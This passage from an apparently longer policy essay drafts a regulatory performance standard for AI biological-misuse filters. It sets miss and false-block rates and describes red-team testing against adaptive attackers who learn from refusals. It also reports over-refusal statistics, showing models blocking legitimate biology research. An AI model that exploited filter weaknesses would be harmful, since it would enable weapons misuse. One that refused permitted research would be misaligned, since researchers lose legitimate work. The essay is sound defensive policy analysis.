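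Neither case concerns chatbots, but the same argument could apply to them. Since *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court has allowed governments to require factual and uncontroversial information in commercial advertising. If courts extend that rule to chatbots, it would probably cover a notice that the user is talking to a machine and a helpline number. SB 243's notice that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" is more open to challenge, because companies can dispute that claim.

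Bans on what a chatbot may say raise a harder problem because they may restrict protected speech. Adam's Law restricts flattery and simulated romance, and New York's second law bans features by category. Defenders can call these product design rules, but critics can reply that the product consists of words. Courts have not settled the question. In a May 2025 ruling in a case over a 14-year-old's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the output of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, was protected speech.

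Courts can also reject a labeling rule because of the label's size. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, partly because the disclosure it required on parody videos could fill the whole screen. A U.S. law that set a minimum letter height, as China's rules do, would therefore need evidence that smaller labels don't work.

Carmakers have not had the same disputes over speech. The warning light in FMVSS 127 is also a government-required message, but it concerns the state of the car, and the main safeguard, automatic braking, is a physical action. Nearly every safeguard for a chatbot changes what it tells the user. American lawmakers therefore have an extra reason to collect evidence before requiring a notice, because a court may ask whether the notice does any good. Limits on an agent's actions, such as a ban on sending money without approval,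 should be easier to defend.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

Federal pre-emption means that national law displaces state law on the same subject. Companies that favour it argue that following fifty sets of rules would be expensive and that the strictest state would in effect set the rules for everyone. President Donald Trump warned states against regulating AI in December 2025 and directed the Justice Department to challenge their laws in court. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states had gone ahead with regulation anyway. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so pre-emption depends mainly on Congress and the courts.

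*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the White House was offering to support federal online safety laws, including age verification, if Congress blocked state AI laws. Free-speech groups objected to that as well.

The states' laws differ, but sometimes only slightly. California and New York both chose three hours for their reminders. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age checks, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age-estimation methods to satisfy both California and Colorado. The definitions of which products are covered differ more, so a company may have to check each state's law separately.

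Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not enacted an alternative. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October under general consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. States can use these laws without specifying a safeguard, but they must then prove, after the harm, that the company should have done more.

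US vehicle law offers a reasonable compromise. Once a federal safety standard covers an aspect of a car's performance, states cannot enforce a different one, but the rule leaves them free to act where no federal standard exists. Congress could apply the same principle to AI. A federal test for crisis protocols would then replace the states' rules on crisis protocols and leave their other chatbot laws in place. A three-year freeze, by contrast, would stop states from acting whether or not a federal agency had written a test.

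## A worked draft of a rule for one AI safeguard

The draft below is a performance standard for a misuse filter that stops widely available general-purpose models from helping with biological weapons. Such a filter is the AI safeguard closest to AEB, but it is a hard case because attackers adapt and nobody knows how many attacks it prevents. The numbers are proposals that a regulator would need to test and consult on.

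*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers evaluate safeguards in five steps. They state what the safeguards must prevent, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work (preferably with outside help), plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is sufficient. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives similar voluntary advice. Neither document sets a pass mark. The draft rule adds one and gives the final decision to a regulator.

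### Clause 1: scope and trigger

> Anyone who offers the public a general-purpose AI model must run a filter that meets this standard if the model, without safeguards, could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. The regulator will presume that a model can do this if it performs at least as well on a confidential set of biology tasks as a model this standard already covers.

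FMVSS 127 applies to vehicles up to a set weight, which anyone can check. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing power used in training, which California uses in SB 53. But NIST warns that computing power has an uncertain relationship to what a model can do, so the draft rule instead covers models that have the dangerous ability.

The rule's wording is close to a threshold that Anthropic already applies. In a September 2026 system card, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A developer that decides such questions alone has a commercial reason to settle doubts in its own favour. The presumption in the rule's second sentence moves the burden of proof to the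 developer once its model matches one already covered.

The duty falls on whoever offers the model, including a company that hosts someone else's model. A carmaker controls the whole car when it leaves the factory, but a misuse filter often runs on the service provider's servers.

### Clause 2: the harm covered

> The filter must block answers that would meaningfully help someone make, obtain or release a known biological weapon, whether the request states or conceals that aim. An answer counts as a miss if expert graders find it at least half as useful for that purpose as the same model's answer without safeguards.

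In the braking tests, a vehicle fails if it touches the target. An AI rule needs an equally definite definition of failure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). The draft rule sets the failure threshold at 0.5, which is arbitrary but lets two laboratories compare their results.

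The test should leave out questions that a textbook answers equally well. NIST's guide concerns the extra risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, and blocking common knowledge would barely reduce that risk. The clause also leaves out new kinds of weapon, because nobody can write a test for a weapon that does not exist. Developers would have to manage that hazard under a process requirement.

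### Clause 3: the maximum miss rate

> The filter may miss at most two of 628 plainly dangerous requests that the developer has not seen. The regulator will repeat the test with new requests every three months and after any significant change to the filter or the model. A developer that fails may retake the test once, with new requests. For the first year, the regulator will publish scores on concealed hazards but will not set a pass mark for them.

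The formula used earlier for deaths per hour also works for test requests. If a filter misses none of *n* independent dangerous requests, the highest miss rate *p* that still fits this result, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5%:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Existing test sets are too small to support a strict limit. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes 15 requests that every model should refuse, with a target refusal rate of at least 95%. A model that refuses only 90% of such requests has a 21% chance of refusing all 15. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) has 46 tasks that conceal a biological hazard.

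| Dangerous requests, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 15, as in *RefusalBench* | 18% |
| 46, as in *BioSecBench-Refusal* | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The draft sets a limit of 1% and uses the 628-request test described earlier. A limit of 0.1% would be better for a harm this serious, but testing for it would take about 3,000 requests with no misses, or 6,300 with two. Fourteen specialists wrote the 107 tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. A regulator would need about six times as many tasks for the 628-request test and 28 times as many for the 3,000-request test.

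The formula counts only independent requests, so using software to reword a few tasks many times may not add to the count. Suppose specialists write 63 tasks and a program produces ten versions of each. If the filter treats all ten versions of a task alike, the 630 requests count as only 63, and a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below about 5%. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST has criticised AI evaluations for relying on implicit assumptions, and the assumption of independence is easy to overlook.

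Some products seem close to the pass mark for plainly dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models, and a handful refused nearly all the dangerous questions, though most answered some. Concealed hazards are much harder to catch. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. These refused between 1% and 62% of the tasks with concealed hazards, so even the best missed more than a third. A pass mark of 1% for these tasks would repeat NHTSA's mistake of fixing a date for something that no product could do reliably, so the draft rule starts with published scores.

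The second attempt in the clause comes from the UN braking regulation. A filter that blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests has about a 10% chance of failing at least one of four quarterly tests. Allowing one repeat of each failed test cuts that to about 0.3%. The repeat also gives a filter that blocks only 99% a better chance of passing in any given quarter, about 10% instead of 5%, but its chance of passing four quarters in a row is still less than one in 10,000.

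### Attackers who learn from each refusal

The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of getting through and that one result does not affect the next. Neither assumption holds when someone is trying to defeat the filter, because each refusal is a clue to what the filter detects, and the attacker chooses the next request accordingly.

Imagine two filters that each miss one test request in 1,000. Filter A misses requests at random. Filter B misses every request written in one unusual form, and that form happens to make up one in 1,000 of the test requests. Both get the same score on average. Someone who wants answers to eight questions needs about 8,000 attempts against Filter A. Against Filter B, the same person has to find the form once, after which all eight questions work the first time. The person can then tell others. A random sample cannot distinguish these filters reliably,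 so the draft needs a second test:

> Independent testers will attack the filter for 1,000 hours using current tools. If they find a method that works on most of their test questions, the developer must fix the weakness before release, or within 30 days if the model is already available.

Anthropic's best filter withstood more than 1,700 hours of paid attempts to get all eight answers in full, so 1,000 hours is demanding but realistic. NIST recommends choosing testers who know the subject and are independent of the developer. It also suggests making their task easier where they have less time or fewer resources than a real attacker. Clymer and colleagues note that banning testers' accounts would slow testing and make the results erratic. They would let the testers continue and add the time they would have lost to a ban.

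Clymer and colleagues go further and estimate risk by combining the time testers need to defeat the safeguards with an estimate of how long people who want to cause harm would keep trying. A filter that takes 200 hours to defeat stops someone willing to spend 100 hours but not someone willing to spend 1,000. This approach is sensible, but the estimate of how long people would keep trying relies on expert judgement. The draft therefore makes the testers' hours the legal test and leaves the estimate of risk to the developer's safety case.

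Fresh tests prevent a developer from passing by training on old requests. Testing often limits how long a weakness can last. A weakness that appears at a random time exists for six months on average before a yearly test, but about six weeks before a quarterly one. The test will find it only if the testers keep up with new attack methods. Clymer and colleagues want them to follow social media and black markets, as a real attacker would.

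### Clause 4: the maximum false-block rate

> The filter may block at most 20 of 3,000 new, legitimate questions about health, medicine and biology as taught in schools and universities. A developer whose service refuses more than 10% of routine research tasks must offer relaxed access under clause 6.

A filter that really blocks 1% of these questions has less than a 4% chance of passing, while one that blocks 0.4% has a 99% chance. The test can be larger than the one in clause 3 because legitimate questions are easy to collect. The regulator should still use new questions each time.

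The clause must specify which questions count. Okonkwo and colleagues contrast the high refusal rates they found on medical questions with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions. Both can be correct, because most sessions have nothing to do with medicine. The researchers could not tell whether the biology filter caused the refusals. The draft avoids this problem by counting every refusal, whether it comes from the filter or the model.

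Engineers still benefit from knowing which part of a system produced a refusal. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 4% of the routine research tasks after reasoning about them, but the company's filter had already stopped 40%. The 16 combinations refused between 7% and 74% of these tasks, which specialists had adapted from published research. Nearly every combination refused more legitimate tasks than concealed hazards. Wintermute and colleagues attribute this to filters that react to words such as "pathogen" and miss hazards hidden in attached data. The two refusal rates were strongly correlated across the combinations (0.91), so the stricter systems were mostly refusing more biology tasks in general.

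This supports separate limits for misses and false blocks. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) likewise treats a refusal rate alone as too coarse a measure, and it evaluates safeguards under a limit on how much legitimate access they may restrict. The two limits need not conflict, since *BioTIER* found that models can refuse more in high-risk areas without refusing more across biology as a whole.

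Anthropic would probably object to the clause. It launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad filter because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The filter also blocks some questions that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. The draft allows this approach if a less capable model adequately answers the questions the filter catches, since the regulator would not count those as blocked. But the regulator must test every route by which customers reach the model, because Okonkwo and colleagues got no such answers through the programming interface.

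### Clause 5: notice when the filter is down

> The developer must check continuously that the filter is working. While the filter is not working, the developer must refuse biology requests or send them to a model that clause 1 does not cover. The developer must tell the regulator within 24 hours of discovering a failure or a method that defeats the filter on most questions.

This clause adapts the malfunction warning in FMVSS 127 but sends the warning to the regulator instead of the user. A developer can check the filter by sending it known dangerous requests at random times and raising an alarm if one gets through.

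Anthropic's system already passes blocked biology requests from Fable 5 to a weaker model, so the fallback is practical. The system would still need a way to identify biology requests while the filter is down. A simple backup classifier could do this if it runs separately from the main filter. It would block too many requests, but only for a few hours.

The 30 days to fix a weakness come from the one-month window in an example by Clymer and colleagues. They call the figure arbitrary, and the developer in their example updates its filter every 24 hours, so a regulator should treat 30 days as the outer limit. The developer should publish an account of the failure only after fixing it. It should also promise not to sue or ban researchers who report weaknesses in good faith, as NIST recommends.

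### Clause 6: who may have the filter relaxed

> A developer may relax the filter for an organisation after checking its identity, its biosafety and security controls, and the work it plans to do. The developer must decide within 30 days, give reasons for a refusal and keep records of use. Applicants may appeal to the regulator.

The researchers who need this exception are a much larger and harder-to-define group than the law enforcement agencies that may switch off AEB, but companies have begun to vet them. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, at the same price. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification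 programmes.

Anthropic had used this arrangement since June, when it gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic says it had already exempted some customers from its filters in 2025, after manually checking that each organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and protected its information. OpenAI runs a similar programme for selected institutions. It reviews their biosafety controls, security and intended use, and keeps some blocks in place for approved customers.

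Most users lose little from the stricter version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research by AI agents, and attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. The loss falls mainly on a narrow group of users. For example, the company lists a protein design score for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2.

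Vetting can fail if the wrong people are approved or if someone steals an approved scientist's login. Anthropic warns that sophisticated groups can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It keeps data from Mythos use for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse. It is also developing a system that would do this monitoring inside the customer's own infrastructure, which would help laboratories with confidential data. The draft also requires records for monitoring misuse but lets the developer choose the method.

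The second is turning away people who deserve access. A company may find it easier to approve a large drug maker than a university group in a poorer country, and OpenAI's programme is open only to institutions that have service agreements with it. NHTSA did not let each carmaker decide which police forces could have an off switch. The draft lets developers check applicants, since they know their systems, but requires them to decide within a time limit, give reasons and allow an appeal.

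### Clauses 7 and 8: deadline and review

> A model released six months or more after this standard is adopted must comply on release. A model already available must comply within nine months. The test and its pass marks expire after 12 months unless the regulator renews or replaces them, but the duty to run a filter continues.

Several companies already run filters of this kind, so they mainly need time to measure and adjust them. The EU gave carmakers two extra years for older car models. That would be too generous here, because a person refused by a new AI model could use an old one. NHTSA gave small manufacturers an extra year, which did little harm because they sell few cars. A small AI company's model may be available to anyone in the world, so the draft sets one deadline for all developers.

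At each review, the regulator should ask whether the requests still resemble what attackers do, whether any product can now detect concealed hazards well enough to justify setting a pass mark, and how many scientists applied for relaxed access and failed to get it.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can run a copy without the filter. Developers can train the model itself to refuse, but further training can weaken its refusals.

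Under the draft, testers would remove an open-weight model's filter and could retrain the model before testing it. The model would fail if it could then give the help described in clause 1. In practice, this would prohibit publishing the weights of such models until somebody finds a lasting protection. NIST lists leaving hazardous biological data out of the training as one possibility. It also suggests offering a model through a programming interface before publishing its weights.

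That is a serious restriction, and it would fall on researchers and small companies that rely on open models. The braking rule has no equivalent restriction. A driver who disables AEB makes one car more dangerous, but a person who strips the safeguards from a model can share the modified model with anyone.

The clause would not stop a developer in another country. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026, according to NIST, but an evaluation does not remove the copies people have downloaded. If an unfiltered model with the same abilities becomes freely available, filters on commercial chatbots will mainly stop people who don't look for that model. This is more a reason to expect the rule to become less useful over time than a reason not to have one now. It also strengthens the case for other defences,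 such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which work whatever model the attacker used.

### The cost to small developers

The objection to Adam's Law about the cost to startups applies here too. NIST accepts that its practices may vary with a developer's size and resources, but exempting small developers from this rule would be dangerous because attackers would look for a service without a filter.

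The trigger already exempts most small companies, since few of them train models with the relevant ability. Many more build products on a large developer's model, and they would inherit its filter without repeating the test. The rule would mainly burden small companies that train or host a covered model themselves. The regulator should write the test requests and pay the testers out of public funds, as NHTSA pays for its own compliance tests. Larger developers could also license their filters to smaller ones, which would save money, but a weakness in a widely shared filter would affect many services at once.

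### Numbers that go out of date

The test requests will go out of date fastest, so they change every quarter. The 1,000-hour figure may go out of date almost as fast, because attackers can use AI too. An hour's work with next year's tools could achieve what takes a week now, so the clause specifies current tools, and the regulator would have to reconsider the number of hours each year.

The 1% limit looks more durable, but it caps the share of dangerous requests that get through, not the number. If people make 100 dangerous requests a year, a filter that just meets the limit lets one through. If use of the model grows tenfold and dangerous requests grow with it, the same filter lets ten through. The consequences of each miss will also grow as models become able to replace rare experts. A regulator should expect to tighten the limit even if filters stay as good as they are.

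For that reason, the numbers belong in an annex that the regulator can change after a short consultation. Companies may lobby every year to weaken the annex, but publishing each filter's scores under the developer's name would make that harder to do quietly.
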